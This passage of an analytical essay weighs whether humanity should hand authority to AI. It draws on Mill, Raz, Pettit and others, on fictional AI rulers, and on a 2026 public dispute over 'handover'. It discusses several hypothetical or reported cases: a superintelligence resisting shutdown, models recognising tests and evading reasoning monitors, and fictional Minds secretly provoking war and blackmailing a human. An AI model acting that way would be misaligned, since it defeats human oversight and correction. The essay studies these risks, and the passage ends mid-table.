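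Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) address that gap in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how safeguards against AI catastrophe might fail. They write human agency as a number between 0 and 1 but say this is only shorthand, because nobody has calibrated such a scale. They separate the influence people have now from their chance of not losing it permanently. Handing a task to AI does not disempower people who can still challenge its decisions, replace it or take the task back.

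They propose measuring smaller steps that researchers can observe, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. If the figures were 80 and 70 per cent, people would stop the behaviour in 56 per cent of cases. Researchers could also test whether delegation is reversible. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations could switch it off for a week each year and see whether the staff can still do the scheduling.

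## Whether a good ruler is enough: the argument since Mill

If a hospital's staff let an AI schedule operations and forgot how to do it themselves, the hospital would lose control of its schedule, but its patients might do better if the AI scheduled well. Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) considers a similar exchange of control for better results in a whole country. People in Mill's day often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. Mill thought this a disastrous mistake, and he argued against it without relying on the usual reply that good despots are rare.

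### Mill's good despot

Mill grants the despot good laws, honest courts, light taxes and the best person in every post. To achieve all this, a well-meaning monarch would also have to be "all-seeing", with correct information about every branch of government in every district, and would have only twenty-four hours a day to use it. Asimov's Machines fit this description better than any king. Mill doubts that any human could do it, but he sets the difficulty aside.

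Mill objects to what a good despotism does to its subjects. Most people think hard about a matter only if they expect to use the result, and under a despot nobody can act on an opinion about public affairs. People still manage their households and trades, and a few study science or train as officials. The rest know as much about government as someone who has never held a tool knows about carpentry. People who have nothing to do for their country also stop caring about it. They become unable to govern themselves or resist a worse ruler. Mill thought the mild rule of Augustus had prepared the Romans to submit to Tiberius, and concluded that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one.

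A considerate despot might try to avoid this by allowing a free press and elected councils. Mill replies that public opinion would then sometimes turn against the despot. A despot who gave way would become a constitutional king, and one who refused would have to crush the opposition or face lasting conflict. The citizens would still be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master", because the despot could take back their liberties at any time.

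Much of Mill's argument is a prediction about psychology, and it may be too pessimistic. Immanuel Kant wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason* as a subject of Frederick the Great, an absolute monarch. Mill could class Kant among the studious few, but people also follow politics in large democracies, where one vote almost never changes the result, so they evidently don't need much prospect of practical effect. Mill's dilemma for the considerate despot is also weaker against Calvin's Machines, which work out who will oppose them and move those people aside before any conflict grows.

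### Mill's exception for the colonies

In the same book, Mill defended despotic rule over peoples he considered too backward to govern themselves. He had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India. Despite the apparent contradiction, Chiu and Taylor argue in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* that he had a consistent theory of how a country becomes democratic. On their reading, an enlightened despot has to make despotism unnecessary by cultivating habits such as obedience, industriousness and national spirit.

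Mill did judge both cases by the same standard, the effect a government has on people's capacities. He also allowed free nations a temporary dictator, if the dictator used the power only to remove obstacles to freedom. But his theory lets the ruler decide when the subjects are ready to govern themselves, and a ruler who profits from staying has a strong incentive to decide that they are not. Mill saw part of this danger and warned that one people may keep another as a "human cattle farm". India became independent eighty-six years after his book appeared, and only after decades of organised demands.

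A superintelligence could apply Mill's exception to all of humanity, since it would exceed everyone by more than Mill believed the British exceeded Indians. By his standard, however, it could rule only while teaching people to manage without it, which Calvin's Machines do not do.

### The case for the better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a stronger defence of good management. He asked how it could ever be right for one person to submit to another's will, and restated his answer in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He called it the service conception, because it holds that authority exists to serve the people subject to it. Its main condition, the "normal justification thesis", is that a person would act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not trying to.

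Suppose someone has to choose repeatedly between two medicines. She picks the right one 60 per cent of the time, and her doctor picks the right one 95 per cent of the time. If she follows the doctor only when they agree, she takes the medicine she would have taken anyway and stays at 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, she has to follow the doctor when they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 41 cases out of 100, and the doctor is right in 38 of those. This is why Raz thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own judgment of the case, not just count as one more reason.

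Raz added a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. Drug dosages easily meet this condition, but the choice of whom to marry probably doesn't. Under his theory, authority therefore has to be established separately for each matter. A machine might have authority over the electricity grid but not over schools, however well it ran the grid. Some critics think even this grants too much authority. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's main test does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. For example, citizens may owe respect to the result of a fair vote even if an expert would have chosen better.

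A related argument starts from competence. The American philosopher David Estlund set it out in order to reject it, and Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), restates it roughly like this:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how anyone reaches them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. If those people hold power, good decisions are more likely, and this makes the government more legitimate.
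4. A government is therefore more likely to be legitimate if power is in their hands.

Estlund accepts that some people know better, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls thinking otherwise the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but she has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Rulers force people to obey, so Estlund thinks they owe those people a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. But reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund replies that educated people may share biases of class, race or sex that cancel the advantage of their education.

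A machine with a long public record of excellent forecasts would weaken part of Estlund's reply, because few reasonable people could deny that it forecast better than they did. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of guardians could have the knowledge and virtue to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might meet the knowledge requirement, so the case against guardians could no longer depend on human limitations. But forecasting skill mostly helps with how to reach a goal. In the Soviet planning example, the best plan depended on how many points a coat was worth, and skill at arithmetic doesn't give anyone the right to decide that value.

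Rost also raises a problem for Raz. People who can't follow an authority's reasoning can still judge it by its record, as legislators judge a central bank by inflation. But a far more capable ruler could influence the figures they judged it by. It would also change society so much that nobody could say how people would have fared without it.

### The kindly master

Estlund's surgeon wrongs a patient by operating without permission. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks something can be wrong even if the powerful party never acts. Suppose an employer can fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets him say what he likes. On most accounts of freedom, the worker speaks freely, since nobody interferes. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) replies that the worker has latitude but not liberty, because he speaks only with the employer's permission.

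Pettit takes this idea from ancient Rome, where a slave with an easy-going master was still a slave. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere at will in that person's choices, by removing an option, replacing it, or lying about it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes Pettit's image of a corridor. Even if every door is open, people are not free while a doorkeeper could easily shut, jam or hide one.

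Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband has legal power over her. Pettit thinks that even if her husband wished her well and regretted having this power, only a change in law or custom would free her from it.

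Mill argues that even a good despot harms people by making them passive. Most of his objection would not apply to a despot who kept people active and well informed, but Pettit's still would, because the people would still have a master.

### Weather, markets and a planner's will

Pettit defines freedom as independence from another's will. Illness and drought make people poorer and narrow their choices, but they don't dominate anyone. They can lead to domination, however, as when a family that has lost its harvest has to accept a moneylender's terms. Pettit supports a welfare state partly for this reason.

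Replacing an impersonal force with a ruler can raise people's welfare and create domination at the same time. Suppose drought ruins a valley's harvest in three years out of ten. A machine then takes over the dams, and harvests fail in only one year out of ten, when the machine sends the water to people who need it more. The farmers eat better, but a farmer may now wonder whether her complaints about the machine will affect her water, a worry she never had about drought.

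The change also has an advantage, because people can reason with a ruler but not with a drought. If the farmers could make the machine reconsider, they would have more influence over their harvests than before. But they probably wouldn't try under Mill's good despot. Mill thought the subjects of such a ruler accept the government's failures as "visitations of Nature" and so don't recognize them as someone's decisions.

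Friedrich Hayek doubted that planners could gather the knowledge they needed, and he also objected to their power. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he argued that people in a complex society must submit either to the impersonal forces of the market or to the arbitrary power of other people. He preferred the market, and thought people find poverty easier to bear if nobody has assigned it to them. A machine that set everyone's income would be a planner in Hayek's sense, even if its results were fair.

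Marxists reply that markets dominate people too. Karl Marx wrote in 1849 that a worker can leave any particular employer, but can't leave the whole class of employers without giving up his livelihood. William Clare Roberts, in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), extends the point to employers, who have to cut costs or lose to competitors. If this is right, machine management would replace one kind of domination with another, and might at least feed people better.

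Whether market pressure counts as domination depends partly on how the word is defined. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, holds that social structures often determine who has power over whom, but that only agents exercise it. Kolodny, in *Replies*, discusses a rival view that a whole system can dominate. In practice, though, a worker with several possible employers can leave a bad one, and voters have often changed the rules of the market, for example by banning child labour. People would have neither remedy against a single machine that employed everybody and predicted every vote. Hayek's two options also leave out a third, a planner whom citizens can overrule and dismiss, and who therefore does not have arbitrary power.

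### Is domination everywhere?

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him if they acted together. One is hostile and two are kind. The slave is plainly not free, because either kind master could join the hostile one, so he depends on their goodwill. Simpson then makes all three kind. The slave is safer, but only because of their goodwill, which Pettit says is not enough for freedom. Everyone lives among people who could combine against them, and a police force strong enough to prevent it would be one more such group.

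Simpson's most vivid case is that of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, who draws water from a village well. Villagers once killed Dalits for this, but now they all sincerely reject caste. Only their convictions stop them from attacking him. If goodwill never counts toward freedom, he is no freer than the slave with three kind masters, which is hard to believe.

If Simpson is right, domination is a poor reason to reject machine rule in particular. Pettit answers that an agent who can interfere with someone differs from the mere possibility that such an agent will form. Neighbours who have never thought of combining are not yet an agent with power over anyone. Nor does the public become a master by keeping the government in check, just as drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road do not thereby have a joint plan to attack cyclists. Lovett and Pettit defend the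 theory against Simpson at greater length in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

Pettit's answer works better for strangers than for neighbours who know each other well, because a village could organise an attack in minutes. But Simpson's own example shows why a single ruler is worse than a crowd. Suppose each master has a 10 per cent chance of turning hostile this year, independently of the others. A slave with one all-powerful master faces a 10 per cent risk. The risk falls to 2.8 per cent with three masters, if at least two have to turn, and to about 0.03 per cent with eleven, if at least six have to turn. Real people influence each other, so the risk from a group is higher than these figures. Eleven copies of one AI model might also all turn for the same reason, which would make a council of them closer to a single master than to eleven independent ones.

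Pettit would add that being under someone's power is objectionable even if that person is very unlikely to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers generally recognise degrees of domination. That makes machine rule a special case, because no human tyrant could watch everyone or govern without the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

Niko Kolodny, an American philosopher, agrees with Simpson that Pettit's ideal cannot be achieved, and proposes a different one. He thinks people mainly object to being another person's inferior. In his view, only individual human beings can be someone's superior in this sense, so it would be a category mistake to rank a citizen below a collective body such as a state. The same reasoning seems to apply to a machine. Someone who hates taking orders from a boss or an aristocrat might therefore prefer to take them from a computer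 that treated everyone the same way. Pettit's theory cannot account for this attraction of machine rule. But the attraction would disappear if a few people owned or instructed the machine, because everyone else would be subordinate to them.

### Can a machine be a master?

Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of those circumstances. A town council fits this definition, and so do Asimov's Machines, since an agent needs neither consciousness nor selfish wants. A defender of the Machines may say that they are not masters, because a master wants things and they want nothing for themselves. Having no interests of their own removes one motive for abusing their power, but they still have that power.

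Lazar asks who holds power when people use an automated system. If its designers or users effectively control it, they have power over everyone else. If the system learned its own way of working, can act otherwise, and operates too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control, it very likely has power itself. Either way there may be a master, and a defender of machine rule has to say which one people should accept.

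The defender could reply that a machine might be unable to misuse its power. Simpson notes that, for Pettit, a person's own scruples don't make others free, but a disabling inner obstacle, such as a phobia, can. A machine that was unable to imprison anyone without a trial would therefore not dominate people in that respect. But people would still need to know that the obstacle was really disabling. Calvin's Machines had the First Law of Robotics built in, and she thinks they reinterpreted it until it let them ruin Vrasayana and Villafranca.

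### Consent and a right to revoke

People can agree to interference without being dominated. In an example of Pettit's that Simpson retells, someone who drinks too much gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and asks the friend to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. The friend can refuse to open the cabinet tonight, but only on terms the drinker set. A friend who kept the key for good, even out of kindness, would be dominating the drinker.

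A population might hand power to a machine on similar terms. The population's consent would not bind people born later, so they would need the right to take the power back. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that such arrangements worked because other Romans could watch the dictator and punish him if he stayed past his term.

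To test whether the same could work for a superintelligence, Rost assumes a very favourable case. The machine has a limited task, it tries to do that task, and human institutions can suspend it and must periodically renew its mandate. It might still be strong enough to resist, and Rost considers what could make it accept being switched off:

- It values accepting human correction.
- Its design makes resistance impossible, however capable it is.
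- It is too weak to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent.
- It works out for itself that keeping people's trust is wise.

The first and last of these rely on the machine's goodwill, so by Pettit's standard the machine would still be a kindly master. People would be free from the machine's will only if its design made it unable to resist them, and Rost says nobody has demonstrated such a design for a machine that capable.

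Rost also expects the limits on the machine's task to weaken even if it never breaks a rule. Legislatures that saw it succeed in one field would sensibly give it another, and in a crisis they would be grateful if it exceeded its powers. A democratic majority could support each step. People can avoid this only by maintaining an alternative, with staff who know how to do the work, and paying for it through all the years when the machine does the work better.

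The Irish legal scholar John Danaher saw a similar trap in much simpler systems. He calls government by algorithm "algocracy", and worries less about secrecy than about opacity, meaning that people could not understand the system even with full access to it. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf. This arrangement wastes less space than a human one, but workers can't find anything without the software. Danaher argues that public decisions made by such opaque systems would lose legitimacy, because people must be able to take part in these decisions and understand them.

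He does not recommend simply getting rid of the algorithms, since they might catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency misses, or judge people with less prejudice than officials do. Instead he examines four ways of keeping people involved, and finds each inadequate by itself:

- Officials could review the algorithm's decisions, but they may not understand them, and if only specialists do, citizens depend on the specialists.
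- Drugs or implants could improve human thinking, but modest improvements would not be enough to follow such complex systems.
- Citizens could record what officials do, but recordings don't explain an algorithm.
- Each citizen could have an AI assistant, but using one well may mean deferring to it.

Danaher supports the last point with an example from chess. When he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best games, and very strong human players could weaken their team by overruling the computer too often. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner rarely helps.

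Danaher's standard of understanding may be too strict. Hardly anyone understands a whole tax code or how a vaccine works, and people reasonably accept both if independent experts can check them and voters can remove those responsible. Danaher sees even this as a compromise to overcome if possible. In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar also questions whether inscrutable AI could ever meet the requirement that rulers give public reasons. In *Automatic Authorities* he goes further, distinguishing what power is for, how it is used, and who has the right to it. Aligned AI would address only the first. He concludes that people should not invite such systems to govern, just as they should not hand power to a benevolent but capricious dictator.

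That conclusion is convincing for a machine that nobody can dismiss, but less so for one with a narrow task, a visible record and a working replacement. Under Raz's theory, such a machine would have some authority, and under Pettit's it would not be a master.

### Two imagined societies

Two well-known fictional societies illustrate different things people might lose. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots called humanoids, whose purpose is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small town and offer free service to anyone who signs over their property. Then they forbid driving, sharp tools and anything else that could cause injury. They calm unhappy people with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to save humanity from war, and made their directive impossible to alter so that nobody could misuse them. When he sees the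 result, he can't alter the directive either. The humanoids operate on his brain and leave him contented. Underhill, the story's main character, then insists that he is happy too.

The Culture, the society in novels Iain M. Banks published from 1987 to 2012, is much more attractive. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds, and nobody lacks anything. People study, travel, throw parties, climb cliffs without safety equipment, or leave. They vote on some large questions, including whether to fight the war in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), and those who reject that war break away. The Minds could read human thoughts, but they consider it disgraceful and shun the one ship that does it.

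| | Safety | Purpose | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson's humanoids | Secure, apart from surgery on the discontented | Lost | Lost |
| Calvin's Machines | Secure | Mostly kept, since people still run mills and canals | Lost without people knowing |
| Banks's Culture | Secure for those who want it | Kept, though some people are bored | Limited, and dependent on the Minds |

Much of the horror in Williamson's story comes from the humanoids' narrow idea of benevolence, though the story is often read as a warning against benevolent machines in general. The humanoids protect people's bodies and ignore everything else people value. Better alignment could fix that, and the result would look roughly like the Culture. Much of Mill's case also doesn't apply to the Culture, since its citizens are curious, capable and often brave.

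The Culture does not answer Pettit's objection. In *The Player of Games* (1988), its secret service wants a bored champion named Gurgeh to compete in a distant empire, and a drone blackmails him into going. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds helps provoke a war without telling the human population. Other Minds disapprove, so the Minds check each other to some extent, but ordinary people cannot check them. People depend for protection on the Minds' good character and their concern for their reputation with one another. Anyone who dislikes this may leave the Culture, but nearly every ship that could take them is run by a Mind.

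## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

In October and November 2026, AI executives, researchers and writers argued in public over whether humanity should accept something like the Culture. The proposal, called handover, is to deliberately transfer authority over society's direction from people to AI. Supporters usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, and would hand over control only once they were confident it was benevolent.

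Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says the idea of handing control to AI is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement has a lot of influence in AI safety research and at AI companies, especially Anthropic. A wider public heard of handover through a series of essays, a lecture at Harvard and, on 25 November, a news report about Anthropic that the company's chief executive forcefully rejected.

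### The case for handing over

In "Against Against Handover" (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defended handing control to AI. He treats the state as a service provider. On that view, people should judge a government as they judge a water company, by what it delivers, and a superintelligence might deliver far more than any human government. But customers trust a water company partly because someone can replace it if it stops delivering clean water, and nobody could replace a ruler more powerful than everyone else combined.

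Alexander describes five arrangements, from limited guardianship by AI to full rule. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks he favours the fifth, which he calls "God", though she isn't certain she has understood him. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". For a more concrete account of handover, Teslo points to *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

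Ways of giving decisions to AI can differ greatly in who decides, who can overrule the decision, and whether people can later undo the arrangement. The table compares four, from the mildest to the most complete. The second is one form a limited guardianship could take, and the last is Alexander's "God".

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can overrule | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes a task, such as driving a car | The user sets the goal and AI chooses the steps | The user and regulators | Yes, while people can still do the task |
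| AI guards against a few dangers, such as war | AI on those matters, people on all others | People, if the terms allow it | Perhaps, if they keep other defences |
| AI distributes income and resources | AI | A legislature, if it keeps that power | With difficulty, because everyone's income would depend on it |
| AI arranges the world as it sees fit | AI | Nobody | Only if the AI agrees |

People who favour giving AI more decisions often point to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for Axios, Madison Mills (2026) attributes a general version of this reasoning to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. On this view, if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps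 wrong, for people to insist on staying in control.

The argument works well for cars because nearly everyone agrees on what to count. If human drivers killed ten people per billion miles and the software killed two, switching to the software would save eight lives per billion miles. A government also has to weigh things that have no common unit, as the Soviet planners did when they compared coats with sheets. Even if a machine had an excellent record of preventing deaths, people could still disagree with its decisions about how much freedom to give up for each life saved. Amodei seems to accept something like this, since he expects people to want to keep control in many cases, even where AI would decide better.

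Other people expect handover without much liking it. An AI developer at one of the big companies told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he could see no other future for humanity once it arrived. Most people would choose benevolent rule over extinction, although Teslo has overheard a few say it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better took its place. But the developer's argument is a weak case against continued human control unless he is right that people can neither stop superintelligence nor remain in charge of it.

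### Consent and purpose

Teslo doubts that handover would be a success even if it went well, because people would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Alexander's own condition also raises the question of consent, because it requires that "we" be satisfied that the AI is aligned. A few thousand people at an AI company might be satisfied without anyone asking the other eight billion.

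Suppose governments did ask, and 60 per cent of the world voted for handover. The other 40 per cent would lose much more than voters lose in an ordinary election. People can usually accept losing a vote because they may win the next one, but after a permanent handover, no later vote would matter.

Teslo also finds few satisfying answers to how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work. Many retired people live well without a job, so paid work can't be essential to a good life. But they often look after grandchildren or help neighbours, and a sufficiently capable machine could do those things too.

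In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) states his objection as "I do not consent". Zhou is not an AI specialist and had mostly stayed out of the argument until his daughter was about to be born. He thinks perfect alignment is impossible because every person, group and machine is a coalition of wills struggling for control, with no single will to align with. No settlement lets all of them win, so a permanent peace would produce permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject it.

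A supporter of handover could answer that human governments aren't perfectly aligned either, and people still reasonably prefer good ones to bad ones. This reply works for a government that people can change, because correcting it every few years limits the harm from its slightly mistaken ideas about what they want. The same mistakes do much more harm if people can never correct the ruler.

Zhou hopes that if enough people write down what they want, a machine that someone puts in charge will remember their words and hand control back. If most people don't want a machine to rule them, a benevolent machine told to arrange the world as it saw fit, as Alexander requests, might begin by giving up control. Anyone sure it would keep control must believe that a benevolent ruler may govern people against their wishes. If it did give up control, people would be back in charge only because the machine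 had decided they should be.

### A future accepted because it seems inevitable

Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October, disputes the assumption that people will lose control to AI whether they like it or not. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, and he says the essay gives his own view, not necessarily the company's. He argues that one urgent problem after another, such as the many software flaws that AI systems were then finding, leaves little time to think about where society is heading.

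According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told an audience that people in the AI industry agree that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He said he despised this consensus, complained that the industry has no positive vision for institutions, and proposed that people use AI to extend their own abilities.

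Ball argues that the believers have been wrong about speed. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about timing but a weak one about the eventual outcome. Wages could rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only when few tasks are left for people, so a healthy labour market now is compatible with either outcome. Ball admits that he could be wrong. He said that if AI-run companies start to outcompete human-run ones, society may have to give up many of the basic principles of liberalism.

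Some people at AI companies believe that competition is already pushing them to hand control to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who writes online as roon. Roon says it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but for decades the organisations that bet on AI have been the ones that succeeded. Whatever their original goal, they end up bringing it about faster and "giving more of oneself to it". Muskets spread through Japan in much the same way, since any lord could refuse them but would then lose ground to lords who adopted them.

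Teslo told the New York Times that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own. They are describing a collective action problem, and people have sometimes solved such problems, as they did in the Montreal Protocol with a trade ban and a fund. Whether handover is inevitable therefore depends partly on whether anyone changes the incentives. Believing that handover is inevitable can also make it more likely, because a company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence regardless has less reason to hold back.

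Susan Calvin also thought the Machines inevitable, but she added that humanity had never had a say in its future. The case for handover doesn't depend on that second claim. Alexander's argument is about how well an aligned AI would rule, and the engineer's is about what might happen otherwise. Ball assumes that people have had some control, since he rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy", and forfeiting something requires having had it. Zhou comes closest to Calvin's view of the past, because if every group is a struggling coalition, humanity has never acted with one will. But he concludes that nothing should rule humanity as though it had one, whereas Calvin was content to let the Machines choose for everyone.

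### Looking for another plan

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejects handover but thinks its opponents have no good plan for living with superintelligence. He considers every alternative he knows of worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. In his view, most AI companies know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution, and they talk about doing something democratic while hoping that people, with the help of wiser AIs, will work out the rest later.

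The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested that people might stay in control by using AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to stop them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but says the plan amounts to gradually improving today's methods and hoping for the best. The plan also requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

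The limit matters because AI could otherwise outgrow people's ability to monitor it. Suppose people can today monitor systems twice as capable as those that exist, and that this ability grows by 50 per cent a year. If AI's capability doubles every year, it will outgrow the monitoring in about 2.4 years. If people could instead start by monitoring systems four times as capable as today's, that would add only another 2.4 years. But if governments held the growth of AI's capability to 50 per cent a year, the monitoring would stay ahead indefinitely.

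An agreement not to build superintelligence would also be hard to sustain. It would help that only a few companies make the most advanced AI, as was the case with CFCs. But refrigerators worked nearly as well with other chemicals, whereas superintelligence would have no substitute. The temptation to cheat would also be greater, because a successful cheat might become too powerful for the others to punish.

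Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has made the more modest proposal that AI companies report how far they have automated their own work, so that governments can see whether they are already handing control to AI. Such reports would not stop a handover, but they would make one easier to notice.

### The exchange between the companies

Rival executives criticised handing control to AI before anyone reported on Anthropic's internal discussions. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026). Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" in return for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch". He also called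 a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at the New York Times' DealBook Summit (Amanda Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

On 25 November, Mills reported that these executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. People familiar with the company's discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also cited a slide, made public during a lawsuit, that summed up the company's hopes for the world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

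Mills listed several of Amodei's own remarks. In February 2026 Amodei told the New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. That month he also told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In November 2024 he said that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. In an essay from the same year, he described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks is worth rewarding in people.

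Some of these remarks are stronger evidence than others that he favours handover. The one about research sounds like a prediction, and the one about weapons depends on what other countries do. The essay is the strongest evidence, because a system that decided everyone's income would be managing a whole society. But he offered such a system as one possibility among others, and said the AI's decisions could derive from human values.

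Amodei answered on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He said some uses might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt to losing their jobs.

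He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz, who has no sympathy for handover, accepts the denial. He says it matches Amodei's other public statements, as far as he knows them. He also calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because anyone who uses AI to write software is already letting it make some decisions.

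Amodei's public position is thus much the same as Altman's and Wang's. His distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply, because many tasks together can amount to governing. An AI that decides one loan application is completing a task, but if copies of the same model decide every loan in a country, they determine which towns get new businesses and who can buy a house. People can lose influence this way without anyone choosing to hand over control. Zhou sees something similar in culture, where videos, emails and conference slides by different people increasingly sound like Claude.

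Anthropic faces this problem in its own work. When it applied to sell shares to the public, it said that each new version of Claude speeds up the development of the next, and that in September Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but he did not say what those limits should be. He also wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors "fully autonomously".

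Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, thinks the line is in the wrong place. He argues that AI companies are trying to replace people with machines, which nobody voted for or would vote for, so Amodei can't consistently claim to support democratic control. Nobody voted for the steam engine either, and democracies have usually regulated new technology after it arrived. But that only works if voters can still change course afterwards, and Lovely fears they will lose that power.

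### How many people want it

Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the share is higher inside the AI companies. This is one person's estimate for a group with no clear boundary. The figure must also depend on which arrangement people have in mind, since someone could want AI to guard against pandemics and still reject Alexander's "God".

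Williams says the general public strongly opposes handover. He is probably right, but polls about AI often cover other issues. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Only 14 per cent were comfortable with one nearby, and 77 per cent worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs. People can object to a data centre because of their electricity bill without having any view about who should govern.

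The results of a direct poll would depend heavily on its wording. Most people might say no if asked whether AI should rule humanity, but yes if asked whether it should make medical decisions when it saves more lives than doctors do. Supporters and opponents of handover could each quote the answer they preferred.

Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible 2028 presidential candidate, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a backlash against the technology.

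### Could anyone know that an AI was benevolent?

Alexander would hand control only to an AI that people had found to be fully aligned, and Teslo asks how they could ever find that out. Passing tests would not prove it, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognised tests. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which is a problem for plans like Barak's.

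Test results are weaker evidence of how a model usually behaves if the model recognises the test, though recognising it doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything. Similarly, a driver who spots a speed camera may have been driving slowly anyway, but her speed past it is weaker evidence of how she usually drives.

Suppose people begin 80 per cent confident that an AI is benevolent, and that a benevolent AI passes their test 95 per cent of the time. A harmful AI passes 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but 95 per cent of the time if it does, because it then imitates a benevolent AI.

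| How often a harmful AI recognises the test | Its chance of passing | Confidence in an AI that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 97% |
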